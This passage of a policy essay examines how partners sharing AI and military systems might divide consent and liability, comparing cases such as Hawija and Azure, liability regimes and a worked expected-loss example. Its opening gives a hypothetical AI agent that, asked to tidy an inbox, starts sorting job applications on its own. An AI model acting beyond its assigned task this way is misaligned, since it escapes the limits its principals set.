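AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, make this worse. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the Act assumes stable risks and clearly separated roles, and that agents widen the existing gaps in what each company knows. An agent told to tidy a manager's inbox might start sorting job applications on its own. The test in Article 25 is whether someone changed the system's purpose, and here no person did. The employer gave the agent access to the inbox and could most easily have restricted it, so the employer seems the best candidate for the provider's duties, or at least the deployer's.

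The AI Act's largest exclusion, in Article 2, covers AI systems that any organisation, public or private, supplies or uses exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. This includes military systems that several states share, so NATO's copy of Maven needs no assessment under the Act. A developer that sells one model to both banks and air forces still has its general duties for the model, but those duties do not include checking the targeting software built on it.

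The Product Liability Directive has no such military exemption, but it would still do little for people in a town like Hawija. They would have to show that the software was defective and that its maker had placed it on the European market. A European court might also have to apply Iraqi law to injuries suffered in Iraq. The army that chose the target would not be liable as the software's manufacturer unless it had written the software itself.

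## The cases compared, and ways to divide consent and liability

For each main case, the table shows who could refuse, when, what they knew, and who answered for the result.

| Case | Who could refuse, and when | What they knew | Who answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosovo, 1999 | Every NATO government before a new phase, and each ally for its own forces | Mostly American intelligence, and little about American missions outside NATO | The European Court never examined what France had done about leftover bombs |
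| Hawija, 2015 | Dutch red-card holders, before the strike | Part of an American file, with no figure for the explosives | The Netherlands apologised and paid for town projects, and the survivors' suit is pending |
| Mosul, 2015 and 2016 | Dutch red-card holders, before each strike | Coalition intelligence that was wrong | The Netherlands paid or offered compensation |
| British bases, 2026 | Britain, when the United States asked | Perhaps too little about individual flights | Untested |
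| Minab, 2026 | American commanders, before launch; apparently no ally | An old record, with warnings that commanders reportedly bypassed | Nobody so far |
| Claude at the Pentagon | Anthropic, in its contract terms | Almost nothing about individual uses | Anthropic lost business |
| Azure and Unit 8200 | Microsoft, at any time | Its own accounts and messages, but not the customer's files | Microsoft ended some services but offered the people recorded nothing |
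| Bing test in India, 2022 | The joint safety board, before the test | Reportedly nothing until users complained | No known penalty for either company |
| AUKUS submarine-finding software | Each state, for its own aircraft | Test results, if partners share them | No known harm |
| Kumma, 2025 | FoloToy and OpenAI, at any time | The bear's conversations, if anyone checked them | FoloToy lost access to OpenAI's models and paused sales |
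| Character.AI, 2024 | The app's maker, and perhaps Google as a supplier | Disputed | Both companies settled on secret terms |

Only Mosul and Character.AI seem to have led to payments to individuals or their families, and outsiders don't know whether the partners shared the cost in either case. The partner with the best information was often the one that most wanted to go ahead, as with the Americans at Hawija and Unit 8200 on Azure.

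The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) left open whether existing liability law suits general-purpose AI, partly because so many developers, application builders, deployers and users share responsibility. Partners in other fields have also faced the problem of shared responsibility, and the law offers at least four ways to handle it.

### States that launch together

The *Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects* (1972) makes states that jointly launch a space object jointly and severally liable for the damage it does. A state counts as a launching state if it launches the object, procures the launch, or provides the territory or facility for it. If a piece of rocket falls on a house, the launching states must pay even if nobody was careless. They can agree how to divide the bill, but the victim's state can still claim the full amount from any one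 of them.

If states applied the space rule to shared military systems, a country that lent a runway for a strike would be liable for the whole loss, whatever it knew about the target. Under Article 16, it would be responsible only if it knew the circumstances of an unlawful act. The space rule would therefore give the host a strong reason to ask questions before it agrees, and victims would not have to find out whose data was wrong.

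States accepted this rule for rockets, which cause damage only by accident, but armies cause damage on purpose. The law of war permits some attacks that kill civilians. Few governments would agree to pay for every lawful strike by an ally, and small states might stop lending tankers and airfields. The rule seems better suited to peacetime systems, such as software that several countries use to direct air traffic.

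The convention also gives individuals only a limited remedy. A state has to make the claim for them through diplomatic channels, normally within a year of the damage or of learning who was liable. If the states can't settle, a commission decides, but its award is only a recommendation unless both states have agreed to be bound. Individuals may instead sue in a launching state's courts.

The convention also does not cover a launching state's own nationals. If the same rule applied to shared AI systems, Iraq might count as a participant because its commanders approved the Hawija strike, and the people of Hawija would then have no claim. A version for shared AI systems would have to drop this exclusion and let victims claim for themselves.

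### States that act together

The *Guiding Principles on Shared Responsibility in International Law* (2020), by a group of international lawyers led by André Nollkaemper and Jean d'Aspremont, cover cases in which several states contribute to one injury. They apply if each state has broken an obligation of its own and nobody can separate the harm each caused. Each state then owes full reparation, and a state that pays can recover a share from the others.

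In their October 2019 text, Nollkaemper, d'Aspremont and colleagues went further than Article 16. Under their text, a state that helps with a wrongful act shares responsibility if it knew or should have known the circumstances, so it cannot avoid responsibility by not asking. A state can also share responsibility for acting in concert with others towards agreed goals. But a state owes no compensation if its contribution was negligible, such as minor logistical support for a major operation.

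Suppose one ally supplies satellite images, another runs software that mistakes school buses for troop carriers, and a third drops the bombs. All three have seen reports of the mistake but continue. Under the principles, the victims' families could seek full compensation from any of the three, provided the obligation the allies broke was owed to the families individually, as human rights obligations are. The families would not have to prove what share of the deaths each ally caused.

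The principles mainly protect victims who can bring only one of the responsible states to court. They also encourage partners to settle their shares of liability in advance. Nollkaemper and colleagues suggested that the risk of joint liability may help explain why the European Union attaches declarations to some treaties, stating which matters are its responsibility and which are its members'.

However, the principles are not a treaty, and their drafters acknowledged that some of their interpretations are new. Courts have not taken a consistent approach. Serbia and Montenegro argued that the ten NATO states it sued were jointly and severally responsible for the 1999 bombing, but the International Court of Justice never ruled on that claim. In a dispute about security at the Channel Tunnel, arbitrators found both Britain and France responsible but refused to infer joint liability merely from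 their duty to cooperate. The European Court of Human Rights has sometimes decided for itself how much each state must pay. When Belgium sent an asylum seeker back to inhuman conditions in Greece, the court ordered Belgium to pay considerably more than Greece.

A larger weakness is that the principles apply only to unlawful acts. If the Dutch courts find that the Hawija strike was lawful, the survivors will get nothing from this model, however many states took part. A state can still answer in other ways. The British prime minister apologised to China after NATO bombed its embassy in Belgrade in 1999, although no British aircraft had fired the missiles.

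### One named entity

Britain took a different approach for self-driving cars. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires each authorised vehicle to have an "authorised self-driving entity", a named body generally responsible for ensuring that the vehicle can still drive itself safely and legally. The entity must be reputable, financially sound and competent, and its name goes on a public register. The government can suspend a vehicle's authorisation while it investigates a suspected failure. It can also order the entity to compensate road users for losses or "annoyance" caused by a breach, according to the law firm CMS's guide, *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*.

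The car's insurer, rather than the named entity, normally pays an injured person first. The Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025) explains that this rule comes from an earlier act, from 2018, and that the insurer then recovers the money from anyone else who is liable, such as the manufacturer. A cyclist hit by a self-driving car therefore doesn't need to understand its software, and the insurer can hire experts and argue with the manufacturer later.

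The Act also protects the person in the driver's seat from prosecution for how the car drives itself. If this person has to take over, the car must signal this in a way they can notice, give them enough time, and keep driving safely in the meantime. In general, the person becomes responsible for the driving again only when that time is up.

The last rule would suit decision-support systems well. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the person who approves the final step can currently be held liable, while the designer of the component that caused the error is not. If an officer has 30 seconds to approve a target, the officer's signature should not relieve of liability the commanders who set that pace or the supplier whose software hid a warning. Armies would have to decide how much time is enough for each kind of target and record how long officers had.

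Naming one entity has disadvantages. The other companies may take less care if they expect that entity to bear all the blame, so it needs a right to recover money from them. The named entity may also not understand every component it has bought. Even the British scheme sometimes relies on more than one body, since a separate licensed operator must oversee any journey without a responsible person in the car.

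The model also needs an authority that can refuse permission. Britain can keep an unsafe car off its roads, and a government could require every talking toy to have a named and insured company legally responsible for it. Nobody has similar power over a system shared by NATO governments, though they could agree on one body to answer questions and pay claims.

The British scheme has not been tested yet. The government cannot authorise any vehicle before a statement of safety principles takes effect, and in June 2026 it was still consulting on a draft, according to *Automated vehicles* (2026).

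### Negotiated indemnities

Partners can also decide by contract who bears a loss. They usually know more about their system than a legislature does, and they can set different terms for each use. For example, a model developer might cover failures of its safety filters, while a hospital covers the results of switching those filters off. Partners can also revise the terms when the system changes, without waiting for a new law.

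As with the talking toys, such contracts do little for the person harmed. An indemnity can also discourage care. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* uses the economics of accidents to argue that a party that bears none of the loss will tend to invest too little in preventing it. A model developer fully indemnified by a toy maker has less reason to fix a filter that fails in long conversations.

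Indemnities therefore work best in combination with joint liability to the victim, an arrangement that European product liability law already allows.

### A worked example

Suppose partners A and B run a shared system, and A wants to loosen one of its limits. Loosening it would earn A an extra $2 million a year but raise the yearly chance of a $100 million harm from 1 per cent to 4 per cent.

The expected loss is the chance of the harm multiplied by its size, so it would rise from $1 million a year to $4 million. The change would add $3 million a year in expected losses but only $2 million in income, leaving the pair $1 million worse off. This calculation assumes for now that victims recover everything they lose.

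If the partners split all losses equally, A bears $1.5 million of the added loss and keeps its $2 million, so it loosens the limit if it can do so alone. If the partner that insists on loosening the limit must bear the whole added loss, A refuses because it would lose $1 million a year. If nobody can sue A, perhaps because it has immunity, B pays for everything and A has even more reason to loosen it.

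Now suppose the change would earn A $5 million a year. A and B together would gain $2 million, but under an equal split B would still lose $1.5 million. If B has a veto, it will block the change unless A offers an indemnity.

| A's extra income | Who bears the added loss | A's yearly gain or loss | B's yearly gain or loss | Likely decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | Both equally | +$0.5 million | −$1.5 million | A loosens the limit |
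| $2 million | A, because it insisted | −$1 million | 0 | A keeps the limit |
| $2 million | B, because nobody can sue A | +$2 million | −$3 million | A loosens the limit |
| $5 million | Both equally, and B has a veto | +$3.5 million | −$1.5 million | B vetoes the change |
| $5 million | A, through an indemnity | +$2 million | 0 | B can agree |

Making the insisting partner pay gives the best result in both versions, because that partner then has to weigh all the costs of the change it wants. It also leaves a cautious partner with no financial reason to block a change worth making.

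But the rule works only if A estimates the risk correctly. If A believes that the chance of harm will rise only to 2 per cent, it expects an added loss of $1 million and loosens the limit to earn $2 million. A may not discover its mistake for years. If the true chance is 4 per cent a year, the partners still have about a 66 per cent chance of going ten years without the harm (0.96^10).

A must also be able to pay. If A has only $20 million, it can't lose more than that, so its added expected loss is only $600,000 a year. Economists call such a company judgment-proof. Insurance would help, because A would pay a higher premium every year that it kept the limit loose. But *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that a judgment-proof company has no reason to insure against losses it would never have to pay. So the law would have to require the insurance, or B would have to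 make it a condition of its consent.

### When the harm is death

Suppose the $100 million harm is the death of ten people. Loosening the limit then causes an average of 0.3 extra deaths a year, or three every ten years. In the version where A earns $5 million, A's gain still exceeds the expected harm and the indemnity satisfies B, but nobody has asked the people who might die whether they consent.

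Societies accept some risk of death in return for benefits, for example by allowing cars. Most people exposed to traffic also benefit from roads and can vote on speed limits. People who live beside a military target in another country usually have neither the benefit nor a vote. Partners should therefore never use an indemnity to settle whether they may take such a risk. They should first agree on which risks to other people they will not accept at any price, and use indemnities only for the system's remaining uses.

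An indemnity also has no effect on some kinds of responsibility. If B is a state and knowingly helps A carry out an unlawful strike, it breaches Article 16 even if A has promised to pay every claim. An officer who commits a war crime remains criminally liable for it, whatever the partners have agreed about payment.

### When nobody can separate the causes

After A loosens the limit, the yearly chance of the harm rises from 1 per cent to 4 per cent. If the harm happens, there is a three in four chance that the old limit would have prevented it. The partners may never find out whether this is true of a particular accident.

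They can still make A pay for the added risk. Suppose they agree that A will bear 75 per cent of any loss and that they will split the rest equally. A then pays $87.5 million of a $100 million loss, and B pays $12.5 million. With a 4 per cent chance of a loss each year, B's expected cost is $500,000 a year. That is the same as before the change, when B had a 1 per cent chance of paying $50 million.

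The partners have to agree on the 1 and 4 per cent beforehand, which gets harder as more companies are involved. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) describes a system in which one company supplies data, a second trains the model, a third adapts it and a fourth deploys it. Proving what each contributed to an accident would be difficult. The companies should at least settle that question among themselves, without making the victim wait for the answer.

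A jury that has to divide the blame may also give the victim too much of it. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 Americans to judge accidents involving generative AI, such as a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice. About 36 per cent put some of the blame on the AI system. The researchers then explained that an AI system cannot legally be at fault and asked the participants to divide the blame again. In the cases where participants had blamed the AI, they moved some of that blame to the victim or the person using the system 27 to 73 per cent of the time, depending on the measure.

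Suppose a juror assigns 40 per cent of the blame for a $100,000 loss to the company that deployed the system, 20 per cent to the user, 10 per cent to the victim and 30 per cent to the AI. If the juror is told to leave the AI out and divides its 30 points equally among the other three, the company has 50 per cent, the user 30 and the victim 20. In most American states the victim can then recover at most $80,000. If the user has no money and each defendant owes only its own share, the victim gets $50,000 from the company. Under joint and several liability, the company owes the full $80,000.

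Nguyen and colleagues therefore suggested joint and several liability for those who deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care. The effect could be smaller in court, where jurors hear evidence and argue with each other, because the study's participants read short descriptions online.

### When the logs are secret

If A keeps its logs secret, B may be unable to show that A had loosened the limit before the accident. A court might then divide the loss equally, and A would still profit from the change.

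Secrecy also makes it harder for victims to win. Suppose A must bear the whole added loss, but victims recover only half of their losses. A then expects to pay an extra $1.5 million a year, so it loosens the limit to earn $2 million. A keeps the limit only if victims recover more than two thirds of their losses. In cases like Hawija, where the government has paid no individual, even a perfect agreement between the partners would do little to discourage risky strikes.

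Partners could agree that if one of them withholds a log, an arbitrator will assume the log counts against that partner, much as courts must under the revised European product liability rules. A military partner may have a good reason for secrecy, such as protecting a spy, so an arbitrator with a security clearance could read the log in private. If the partner refuses even that, it can keep the log secret but should pay the claim.

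### Recorded dissent

When partners make a decision, any partner that objects can write down which use it opposes, why, and what would change its mind. Such a record could have settled whether OpenAI advised Microsoft against the Indian test, and whether an ally objected to an early plan for Hawija. It would also identify the partner that insisted, as the rule in the worked example requires.

A written objection does not excuse a partner that keeps helping. If a government records its belief that a strike is unlawful and then refuels the bombers, that record is evidence of what it knew. Officials might therefore avoid putting objections in writing, so the agreement should also require a record of when a partner received a warning and did not respond.

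A partner that objects to a use should also have to give something up. Otherwise a cautious partner could object to every use, still share the income and leave the others with the losses. A company that objects should give up its share of the income from that use, and a state should withhold its aircraft or data. Partners will then object less often, and an objection will be a stronger sign of serious concern.

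### Shared logs

British plans for self-driving cars show what a useful log might contain. The Department for Transport expects cars to record when they start and stop driving themselves, when a person touches the controls, and when they make an emergency manoeuvre or detect a collision. Most entries would be a short line of text with the time. After a collision, the car would also save data from its sensors.

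A log for a targeting system could similarly record the software version, the age of the information about each target, any warnings the user dismissed, and how long the user looked at the file. Each partner should keep its own copy of the log so that no partner can delete the only record.

The British government is considering making companies keep the data for 39 months, which covers the three years people have to claim for an injury and three months to retrieve the data. That would be too short for a secret military operation. Under that rule, records of the June 2015 strike on Hawija could have been deleted in September 2018, more than a year before the public learned that the Dutch had carried it out. The period should start only when a government publicly acknowledges its part in the operation.

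A log is also useless to people who can't get access to it. The British government has not yet decided whether to force car companies to share data with insurers. Keoghs, a law firm, says in *Autonomous Vehicles Policy* that without such a duty the burden of proof "could become untenable". Military partners have promised each other even less. West (2024), in *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI*, discussed a non-binding declaration endorsed by 54 states. It says each state's own defence staff should be able to audit its military AI, but that measure does not mention allies. West argued that existing rules on command and state responsibility are enough to hold people accountable. However, an ally or a court cannot apply those rules well without the records.

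The partners would also have to mean the same thing by each log entry. In one country, "approved" might mean that an officer studied recent images, and in another only that an officer pressed a button. The National Interest's *Shared Responsibility* proposed that the United States and its partners develop a common technical glossary for AI and test their systems in conditions close to those of a real coalition. Such tests could reveal these differences before anyone relies on the logs.

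### Renewed consent after updates

Partners such as the AUKUS countries can't review every small update, so they need a threshold for asking for consent again. It should apply to the total change since the last version everyone approved. Suppose A and B require new consent for any update that raises the yearly chance of harm by 0.5 percentage points. A then releases 50 updates in a year, each adding 0.06 points. No single update reaches the threshold, but together they raise the chance from 1 per cent to 4 per cent, as much as the change B would have vetoed. If the partners compare each update with the version they last approved, A has to ask again at the ninth one.

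In practice nobody can measure risk this precisely, so the threshold would have to be an error rate on a fixed set of tests, such as the test recordings for the submarine-finding software. An urgent security fix could go in first and be reviewed within days. If a partner doesn't reply to an ordinary request, the old version should stay in use, because otherwise A could get changes accepted by sending more requests than B can read.

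Users also need to know when permission has changed. Under the Automated Vehicles Act, a person who could not reasonably have known that the government had withdrawn a car's authorisation keeps their protection from prosecution. An officer who relies on a targeting tool should have similar protection if nobody told them that their government had withdrawn its consent.

### Compensation funds

A fund can pay victims without deciding which partner caused the harm. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* cites the American vaccine injury fund, which is financed by a tax on each dose. About 60 per cent of its awards come from settlements in which the government does not find that the vaccine caused the injury. The nuclear industry also requires all operators to contribute to a common insurance pool.

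The fund solves the victims' problem much better than the partners' problem. If 100 companies pay equal amounts into it, A bears a hundredth of the added $3 million, or $30,000 a year, and will loosen the limit for any gain above that. The fund should therefore charge more to companies with looser limits, and recover money from a partner that insisted on a dangerous change. British car insurers already recover money this way after paying the victim.

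Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, questioned whether governments should fund such schemes for AI. Vaccines protect the public, but many AI products mainly benefit the companies that sell them. That is a good reason to make the companies pay for a fund, but not to do without one. Tran also thought rivalry between states would make a worldwide fund hard to create. A fund for one coalition or one country's toy market seems more realistic.

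A coalition fund could pay civilians soon after a strike, whether or not the strike was lawful, with each member contributing according to its part in the campaign. Staff could interview families and examine damaged houses while the evidence was fresh, avoiding the difficulty the Dutch had in establishing losses in Hawija many years later. The Dutch objection that victims of later strikes would expect the same would still apply, but being able to expect payment would be the fund's main advantage for families.

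Armies might treat the fund as a cheap alternative to investigating their mistakes. Accepting a payment should therefore not stop a family from suing, though a court could deduct the payment from any later award.
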